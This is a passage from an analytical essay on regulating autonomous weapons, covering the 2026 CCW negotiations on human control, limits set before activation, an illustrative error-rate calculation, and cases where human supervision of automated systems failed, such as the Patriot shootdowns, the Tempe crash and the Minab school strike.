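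Several of these states were still willing to accept the change because another sentence in the paragraph stated that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly. Greece thought this sentence made it clear enough that the control was human. Canada preferred the original phrase but could accept the new one if the text still stated that people determine how much control an attack needs.

Bangladesh was uneasy about the same sentence because, if control can be indirect, human involvement might become remote or merely procedural. It wanted a person to judge the anticipated effects and circumstances of the attack, and thought a general legal assessment would not be enough. The objection is serious because the commander who launched a weapon to search a province for a week, under orders and with a legal opinion on file, could be said to have exercised indirect control over the destruction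 of the tractor.

The ICRC offered a way to settle part of the dispute. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. IHL does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC did not regard this as a new standard, because it follows from rules that already bind anyone who uses a weapon. It shared New Zealand's concern that users should act on their judgement about an attack, and not stop once they have determined that it is lawful.

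This addresses Israel's concern, since a commander can limit a weapon's effects before launch without supervising it constantly. It also addresses Bangladesh's concern better than the phrase "directly or indirectly" does, because signing a vague order does very little to limit those effects. It doesn't settle how much people must be able to do after activation. One proposed edit would have required them to remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be unworkable in air defence.

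States adopted the reversed order, and how much they lost by dropping the old one depends on the surrounding text. After the adoption, Italy described control as something people exercise directly or indirectly, and France said the report reaffirmed that humans exercise control over autonomous systems. A government could hardly argue from this text that software alone is sufficient. But the old phrase made human control part of the requirement itself, and its supporters now have to rely on the explanation attached to the requirement.

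Russia's position shows that states can agree on wording without agreeing much on substance. According to Acheson, Russia tried in 2019 to remove every mention of human control. In September 2026 it described human control over these weapons as an important element in complying with IHL, and added that each state should decide on the forms and methods for itself.

### The measures that were supposed to secure control

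The December draft followed its requirement with a list of measures that states "should" take. They were to:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
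- make timely deactivation possible, or build in a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Limits of this kind restrict what a weapon can do while nobody is watching it, so the list was arguably more important than which of the two nouns came first.

By the summer, the rolling text no longer included the restriction to military objects. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended that the text limit autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature" and ban those that target people directly. During the session, it reminded delegates that an earlier version had included the limit to objectives by nature. States do not seem to have restored it.

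The words "by nature" considerably narrow what a weapon may target. Under IHL, an object can also become a military objective because of its location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature and will normally still be a lawful target next week, but a farmhouse is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. If they leave after a weapon has been activated, it may strike what is once again a civilian home. The ICRC argues that limiting targets to objectives by nature greatly reduces this risk. The limit would not have protected the tractor, because the weapon mistook it for an armoured vehicle.

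The chair's wording for the last week also omitted the limit on the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The ICRC specifically said that the words were not redundant, so some delegations evidently thought that a general reference to the scale of an operation already covered the limit. A specific number is easier to write into an order, and easier for an investigator to check, than a duty to limit scale.

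More fundamentally, delegates disagreed about whether the measures were duties at all. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" turned essential safeguards into options. Egypt and the ICRC insisted that all the measures were necessary. The ICRC pointed out that the list was already undemanding: it set no maximum area or time, it reflected existing military practice, and some items required only that a user be able to do something. Canada held that the measures were not obligations and need not all apply together, because circumstances differ. According to Reuters, the United States also sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgement.

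Canada is right that a naval mine-hunter and a drone over a city do not need the same limits. The ICRC's proposal allowed for this because each army would have chosen its own limits, whereas an optional list also lets an army set none.

It is less clear what happened to the rule against a weapon that changes its own mission. On the last evening, Türkiye still referred to a paragraph, by then numbered 36D, and said it did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised. The following week, France listed limits on such changes among the elements that were missing or needed more work. Negotiators may have cut the provision in the final hours, or kept a version that France considered too weak.

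France and the United States said that the group had not settled how states should review modified systems. The December draft had called for a review of any change that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects or engages its targets. The United States said the group had lacked the time to settle the matter, and wanted it to keep discussing when and how to conduct such reviews.

### Accountability and the chain of command

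The December draft mentions the chain of command three times, but only the third mention includes the word "human". The list of measures refers to a "responsible chain of command and control", and a provision on training refers to the "responsible chain of command". Under the part on accountability, states "must ensure individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

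The draft's passage on accountability improves on principle (d) of 2019, which did not specify who had to ensure accountability or who would be held accountable. The draft assigned the duty to states and made individuals answerable. Moyes's main criticism still applies, because an army could comply by punishing a commander for an attack that the commander had no realistic way to foresee or prevent.

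Other provisions in the draft would have helped with that problem. States were to give personnel interfaces they could understand, and to train them in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances they are likely to meet. States also had to maintain effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations of IHL, and to act on the results. An investigation could have traced the attack on the tractor to the people who chose the province and the week. The draft did not require states to show the findings to anyone outside their armed forces.

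In den Bosch counted measures on responsibility and accountability among the elements that the group agreed in September. India said the agreed elements built on the eleven guiding principles and made them concrete. France, however, listed how to put accountability into practice among the subjects on which experts still had work to do.

### What the report commits governments to

Türkiye's long statement just before the adoption shows how a reluctant government can join a consensus. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It took the word "must" in the text to refer to obligations that each state already had, which in its own case exclude those of Additional Protocol I, a treaty it has not joined. It said that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control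 over a weapon in every phase of its use. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

This is consistent with the position of the ICRC, which also derives the need for control from existing law. The disagreement is over how much that law requires. The ICRC holds that it obliges people to limit the effects of each attack, and that the measures are the minimum needed to do so. Türkiye treated the text as a "technical reference". Consensus that control is needed to comply with the law therefore resolves little of this disagreement.

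Austria was disappointed for the opposite reason. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Yet both wanted negotiations to begin, and Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient foundation for them. Their preference is understandable, because states could try to restore the missing provisions during negotiations, while rejecting the report would have left them with nothing that Russia and the United States had accepted.

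The report recommended that the coming Review Conference, which the CCW parties hold every five years, endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. In October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution, and 163 states backed its call to negotiate. Shortly before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

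Governments had already set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland was open to combining binding and political commitments. Panama doubted whether another round of discussion was worth the money, and proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if states could not agree on anything better.

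France would have accepted a negotiating mandate but was prepared to settle for one that everyone could support. India wanted the group to deliberate further and to compare how states apply the principles at home. The United States asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions and technical subgroups. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

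The conference opened on 16 November and ran some hours over schedule, ending early in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

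Part of the dispute was over wording. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing a Swiss broadcaster, that the conference's Swiss president said states had chosen "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The Associated Press reports the word as "elaborate". Under either wording, states are to work on an instrument but have not promised that it will be a treaty.

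Under its new two-year mandate, the group is to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But states have postponed the decision on legal status to 2028, when any party that opposes a treaty will still be able to block it under the consensus rule.

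Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

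States that want binding rules could now write them outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The October vote suggests that many states would sign such a treaty. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and South Africa's warning carries some weight because it wants negotiations itself. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would not bind some of the governments most interested in these weapons. Staying in the CCW keeps those governments in the talks. In September they accepted that human control is necessary, but they also helped remove many of the details about how to exercise it.

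## Limits set before a system is activated

The person who activates an autonomous weapon can decide in advance which kinds of object it may attack, where, for how long and how many times, but does not choose the particular target. These limits still work when an enemy jams the radio link, which would disable a supervisor's stop button. Several of them were on the list of measures that states argued over in 2026.

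*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, describes three ways to control an autonomous weapon. People can restrict the weapon itself, control its surroundings, or supervise it while it runs. Armed forces already combine these methods. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. The ICRC worries that this restraint is weakening as armed forces develop offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

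### Judging strikes before they happen

Before activating an autonomous weapon, people have to judge whether an attack would be lawful, because the weapon then selects targets without them. The ICRC concludes that a commander must make sure that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. She must also allow for changes she can reasonably foresee. The possible strikes are few and similar for a gun that defends a ship against missiles on the open sea, but nobody could think through every strike that might be made by a weapon that searches a town for a week.

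This reasoning depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute. On one view it begins when the weapon detects a target, but no person is making a judgement at that moment. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, as it would be from a laid mine. The ICRC agrees, and counts each engagement as a separate attack. Article 36 feared that the meaning of "attack" would be broadened, which the ICRC's interpretation would prevent. Some states prefer to assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong together, for example when several loitering munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system.

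### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in particular circumstances. A shell that fails to explode one time in twenty is not very reliable, but the gunner knows roughly where it will land. Nobody can foresee who will step on a landmine, even if it reliably explodes when someone does.

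The ICRC also distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which means knowing how a system works, from predictability in the broad sense, which means knowing the outcome. The mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense but not in the broad one.

More testing can reveal how often a weapon fails, and better engineering can make it fail less. Limits on the area, time and surroundings in which it is used make its effects easier to predict without changing the weapon. These limits help less when it is unclear how the weapon works, as can be the case with machine learning. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, even if they would be used only in a small area.

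### The limits available to a commander

A limit on targets covers both the type of object and how narrowly the target profile describes it. A profile that combines heat, weight and speed matches fewer things than one based on heat alone. Programmers can also add a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, but it will not include a field hospital that opened after the list was compiled.

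A strict limit of one kind can partly make up for a loose limit of another kind. Boulanin and colleagues think a weapon that runs for a long time needs a narrower target profile, tighter boundaries and a fail-safe, such as a mechanism that shuts it down if it leaves its area.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions already sets a numerical limit. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon holds fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one can detect and engage a single target object, destroy itself, and deactivate itself. The anti-tank shell that delegates discussed in 2018, which releases two munitions, seems to fit this exception.

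Control of the surroundings usually means keeping civilians out. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships by radio for the few hours that a weapon is active. On land, armies have relied on fences and warning signs around minefields, and a 1996 protocol to the CCW made fencing and monitoring compulsory in many cases. Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to reduce the risk to civilians. Most states evidently agreed about anti-personnel mines, which they banned in 1997. A fence has to last as long as the mines do, which is much harder than keeping an area of sea clear for a few hours.

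### Objects that are military by nature

A radar is a military objective by nature. A hill may become one by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if enemy troops are sleeping there. Destroying any of them must also bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Radars, tanks and warships are safer targets for an autonomous weapon partly because they remain military objectives. The ICRC gives the contrasting example of a bus carrying soldiers, which may be civilian again before the weapon finds it. An object's purpose is even harder to include in a target profile, because it depends on what the enemy intends to do.

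Military equipment is also easier to recognise. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine. A weapon that looks for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks. A better sensor would not solve this problem if the soldiers and civilians drive the same model, because a weapon that recognises the model perfectly will attack both.

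Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature reduces the risk to civilians but does not remove it. A military radar may stand on the roof of a block of flats, and a target profile that matches radars contains no information about the people below. The commander would have to choose an area that excludes such sites.

The ICRC argues for banning autonomous weapons that target people partly because a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it.

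### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that a weapon searches farmland for armoured vehicles, and that it wrongly attacks one in fifty of the civilian vehicles that resemble them. This is the error rate in the imaginary test report on the tractor. The average number of wrongful attacks in a mission, E, is then:

E = p × (dA + rAT)

Here p is the chance that the weapon attacks a lookalike, d is the number of lookalikes per square kilometre at the start, and r is the number that arrive per square kilometre per hour. A is the area in square kilometres and T is the time in hours. So dA is the number of lookalikes present at the start, and rAT is the number that arrive later. The example uses the invented values p = 0.02, d = 0.5 and r = 0.25.

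In a four-hour search of 100 square kilometres, the weapon encounters 50 lookalikes at the start and 100 more later. With a 0.02 chance of wrongly attacking each one, the expected number of wrongful attacks, E, is 0.02 × 150, or 3. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 1 − e^(−E), or 95%. This holds if the weapon inspects each lookalike once, errors are independent, and there is no cap on the number of attacks.

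| Area | Time | Lookalikes | E | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 4 hours | 150 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 km² | 1 hour | 75 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10 km² | 4 hours | 15 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 7.5 | 0.15 | 14% |

Area matters more than time in this example. Reducing the area to a tenth reduces E to a tenth, whereas shortening the search from four hours to one only halves it. Even an instantaneous search of 100 square kilometres would produce one wrongful attack on average, because the area already contains 50 lookalikes.

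The smallest search still has about a one in seven chance of a wrongful attack, and IHL does not set an acceptable percentage. An army could also undo the benefit by repeating the search. Ten one-hour searches of ten separate plots have a combined E of 1.5, the same as a single one-hour search of the whole area. Splitting up the search lets someone check each result before ordering the next one, and stop after the first mistake.

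### Errors that occur together

Errors are often not independent. Low sun affects every vehicle in a field, and copies of a weapon that run the same software share its faults. Suppose the weapon makes no errors in nine missions out of ten, but in the tenth the light causes it to attack a fifth of all lookalikes. The average error rate is still one in fifty, and E for the largest search is still 3. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in that search falls from 95% with independent errors to about 10%, but a mission in bad light produces 30 wrongful attacks on average.

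Restricting this weapon to ten square kilometres for one hour lowers the chance of a wrongful attack only slightly, from 10% to about 8%. But it reduces the average number of wrongful attacks, in missions that have any, from 30 to 1.5. To tell which of the two weapons they have, planners would need to know whether the errors in the tests occurred together, as well as the average error rate.

A cap on the number of attacks is most useful against errors of this kind. A cap of three would limit the bad mission to three wrongful attacks. A cap does less to prevent the first mistake. If errors are independent and no real targets are present, the largest search with a cap of one still has a 95% chance of a wrongful attack, although the average number of wrongful attacks falls from 3 to 0.95. If the search would also have led to three correct attacks on average, mixed randomly with the wrongful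 ones, the single permitted attack would be wrong about half the time.

### Where the calculation fails

A commander may not know the densities. Someone can count vehicles from the air just before the launch, but the arrival rate is a forecast. If a market day makes arrivals four times as frequent, the chance of a wrongful attack in the smallest search rises from 14% to 26%. Fighting also makes people move, so a strike on one tank may send families from the nearest village onto the road, causing arrivals to peak while the weapon is still searching.

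The value of p comes from tests, and an enemy will try to change it. The ICRC expects users to understand how spoofing, countermeasures and bad weather affect a weapon's sensors, much as the user of a laser-guided bomb needs to know how smoke affects the laser. An enemy could also put decoys next to houses. The weapon would then attack the decoys, which its designers never counted as civilian lookalikes, and harm the people in the houses.

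The formula counts civilians who enter the area after launch only if the weapon might mistake their vehicles for targets. If the weapon correctly attacks a tank and kills children who have just walked up to it, E does not include them, so the commander needs a separate estimate of bystanders to judge proportionality.

These faults make the formula a poor way to estimate the number of mistakes. It is more useful for comparing possible orders and for showing planners what they don't know. A commander who cannot give a rough range for d and r should probably not activate the weapon. In the ICRC's view, using such a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack.

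### The military objection

Armed forces can object that tight limits remove the reason for having the weapon. An army sends out a loitering munition because it does not know exactly where the enemy's tanks are. If the weapon may search only ten square kilometres for an hour, someone must first narrow the tanks' location to that area, perhaps by flying a crewed aircraft past enemy air defences. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that commanders may believe they have a duty to use autonomous weapons where this reduces the danger to their own forces.

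Some experts at the study's 2019 workshop expected technology to make strict limits unnecessary, since a more sophisticated weapon would need less control by its user. The formula partly supports them, because reducing p from 0.02 to 0.002 would let the army search ten times the area at the same risk. However, this works only if p stays low against an enemy trying to raise it, and it does not help with trucks that soldiers and civilians both drive.

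The objection is weak for the defensive systems that armies have used for decades. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is valuable for its speed and does not need a large area or much time. Limits can also be looser where there are few civilians. If lookalikes in a desert are a hundred times rarer than in the example, the largest search has only about a 3% chance of a wrongful attack. When Boulanin and colleagues considered fictional weapons used on land, at sea and in the air, they found no single combination of controls that suited every case.

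In populated areas the objection is largely correct, because limits tight enough to protect civilians would prevent most wide searches. Losing that military value is a real disadvantage, but it does not make the search any safer. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Feasibility depends partly on military considerations, so the commander may weigh the danger to the aircraft's crew, and the law will not always require the slower method.

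An army that wants wider limits can partly compensate by watching the area while the weapon operates. Boulanin and colleagues think it will need such supervision anyway, except in the most static and predictable surroundings.

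## Human approval and intervention during operation

A person in or on the loop has to complete several steps in time to change what the system does. The ICRC said in 2019 that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a way to intervene, such as a communication link. It warned that supervision is "not a panacea", because people who watch machines make predictable mistakes.

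### The five steps of an intervention

Suppose a supervisor is watching video from a weapon that searches farmland for armoured vehicles, and the weapon has just selected a farmer's tractor as a target. She must complete five steps to save the farmer.

1. *Notice.* She has to notice that the weapon has selected something. She may be watching another screen, or her attention may have lapsed after hours in which nothing happened.
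2. *Understand.* She has to realise that the target is a tractor. If her display shows only a red symbol for an armoured vehicle, she cannot tell.
3. *Decide.* She has to conclude that she should stop the attack. She may hesitate to overrule a system that is usually right, or need permission from a superior who does not answer. The ICRC also mentions the "moral buffer", the weaker sense of responsibility that people can have when a machine stands between them and the act.
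4. *Act.* She has to find the right control and use it correctly.
5. *The system obeys.* Her command has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to be able to carry it out. An enemy may have jammed the link, or the weapon may already be in its final dive.

The time an operator needs to intervene is the sum of the times for each step. If she takes three seconds to notice a problem, four to understand it, three to decide and one for each of the last two steps, the intervention takes 12 seconds. If the weapon can break off its attack only in the first ten seconds after selecting a target, she will be too late, even though each step was quick. Finland told the UN expert group in September 2026 that every weapon has such a point of no return, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate.

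The chances of failure also compound across the steps of an intervention. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole intervention succeeds 59% of the time. A stop button that never failed would raise this only to 66%, because the other four steps could still fail.

Engineers can make a lost link less dangerous. In the same debate, China mentioned small weapons that deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, and Finland pointed out that a weapon's own software can abort an attack when a person no longer can. Neither feature would prevent an attack on the tractor if the link worked and the software still classified it as a tank.

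### Eighty seconds per target

When people approve each action in advance, they don't have to stop a weapon already in flight, but software can propose targets much faster than people can check them. If it proposes 90 targets an hour and two officers split the reviews equally, each officer must review 45 an hour, which leaves 80 seconds per target with no breaks.

Now suppose that a proper check takes three minutes, because the officer has to find a recent image, look for civilians and consult a no-strike list. Each officer can finish 20 checks an hour, so the two officers can check 40 of the 90 targets. The backlog grows by 50 targets an hour and reaches 400 after an eight-hour shift. An army at war is unlikely to accept that. The officers will probably shorten the check or approve some targets without one, and the records will still show a human approval for every strike.

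Properly checking all 90 proposals the software makes each hour takes 270 minutes of work, which requires five officers. The alternative is to limit the software to 40 proposals an hour. Only a commander can make either change, so telling the two reviewers to be more careful would achieve little. Requiring both officers to approve every target would make matters worse, because each would have only 40 seconds per target.

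Sorting the targets first might help. If the officers spend 30 seconds on each of the 90, they use 45 of their 120 minutes and have time left for 25 full checks. But this works only if the doubtful targets look doubtful after 30 seconds, and a school that a database lists as a barracks may not.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into how an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery detected it. The Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply.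 They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew noticed the aircraft, decided and acted in time, and the system did what they wanted. Only their decision was wrong, because almost all the information they had was misleading. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering missiles available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and had a poor picture of what else was flying.

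Training made the mistake more likely. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and they practised on generic threats more than on false alarms. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

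US Central Command found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). This is compatible with the British findings, which criticised those procedures and rules.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch. Although more people were involved this time, the three groups' agreement was weak evidence because they did not reach their conclusions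 independently. The published summary did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a faster missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". This protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles. A crew that saw a missile symbol should then have put the chance that it was correct at only about 50%, even though the software classified more than 99.9% of friendly flights correctly.

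The board called the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. It still recommended more operator oversight and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. Operators could have made little use of more authority without better information.

### The Tempe crash

In the 2018 crash of the Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, intervention failed at the first step because the operator was watching her phone. The best record of the final seconds is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

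| Seconds before impact | The automated driving system | Warning to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | None |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | None |
| 0.2 | Starts a plan to slow down gradually | A sound |

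The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

The system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions every time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although test drivers sometimes encountered them. They had added the one-second suppression of braking because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave no signal that it had begun.

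An attentive operator would still probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped it in time. A warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for most drivers, who need about a second to react. The car could have braked at once, but its designers had ruled out emergency braking when it could only make a collision less severe.

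The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Uber's cameras could have revealed such behaviour, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, but after the crash it put one back and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

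The NTSB cites research in fields from air traffic control to industrial monitoring suggesting that people are very poor at watching a machine for failures, and worse when failures are rare. Test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A more reliable car would have needed intervention less often, but its operator would have been more likely to miss the moment when it did. Laws that require a driver to take back control on request rely on the same kind of attention.

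### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets, and people decide whether to attack them. It is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves the target before the munition strikes it. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) distinguishes between the two. It says that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, and treats the reported harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran as a matter of military AI more broadly. But a person who approves recommendations without checking them has little more influence over the choice of target than someone who launches an autonomous weapon.

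The best-known account of such approvals is *'Lavender'* (2024), an article about Gaza in the magazine +972. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the article, officers often checked only that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases.

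The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its systems were databases and tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions and the army's own rules. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because the officers were anonymous and the army's statement described what analysts must do but not how long they spent on it. Twenty seconds would be enough to confirm a name and sex, but hardly enough to examine the intelligence behind a recommendation.

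On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, the school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Walls separated it from the compound by about 2017, and images from the following year showed a football field. An analyst recorded some of the changes in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

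US planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war (Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026)). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. This average of one target every 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone spent on a review, because many teams worked in parallel and could have prepared targets before the war.

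Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the department had cut its civilian-protection staff. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The company has since built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

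Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. That may well be true of the Minab strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The Pentagon has not released the full inquiry, so these details rest on what officials told journalists. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day were indiscriminate attacks, which would be war crimes.

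Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison fits the reviewers but not the missiles, which hit the place that people had selected. A reviewer would not have discovered the school by spending another three minutes on the same database entry. The reviewer needed a recent image or the analyst's 2019 note, and enough time to look at it.

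### Experiments on people who supervise machines

Accidents show that people sometimes trust a machine too much, but not how often they do. Experiments can compare people with and without automated advice.

Early experiments on automation bias used flight simulators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time. Psychologists call missing an event an error of omission and following bad advice an error of commission.

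Professionals made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. When a false message reported an engine fire, the pilots shut down the engine although other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. These studies are old and small, and used much simpler automation than today's, but they showed that a person can have the correct information in view and still not use it.

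*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger study, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting, although the study compared people with different levels of AI knowledge and did not test a course. Its participants were also members of the public who faced no real consequences.

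Holbrook and colleagues (2024) put people under more pressure in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Before a simulated drone mission, the researchers showed more than 500 participants pictures of civilian victims, which gave them reason to take the mission seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, decided which targets were enemies, and received a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

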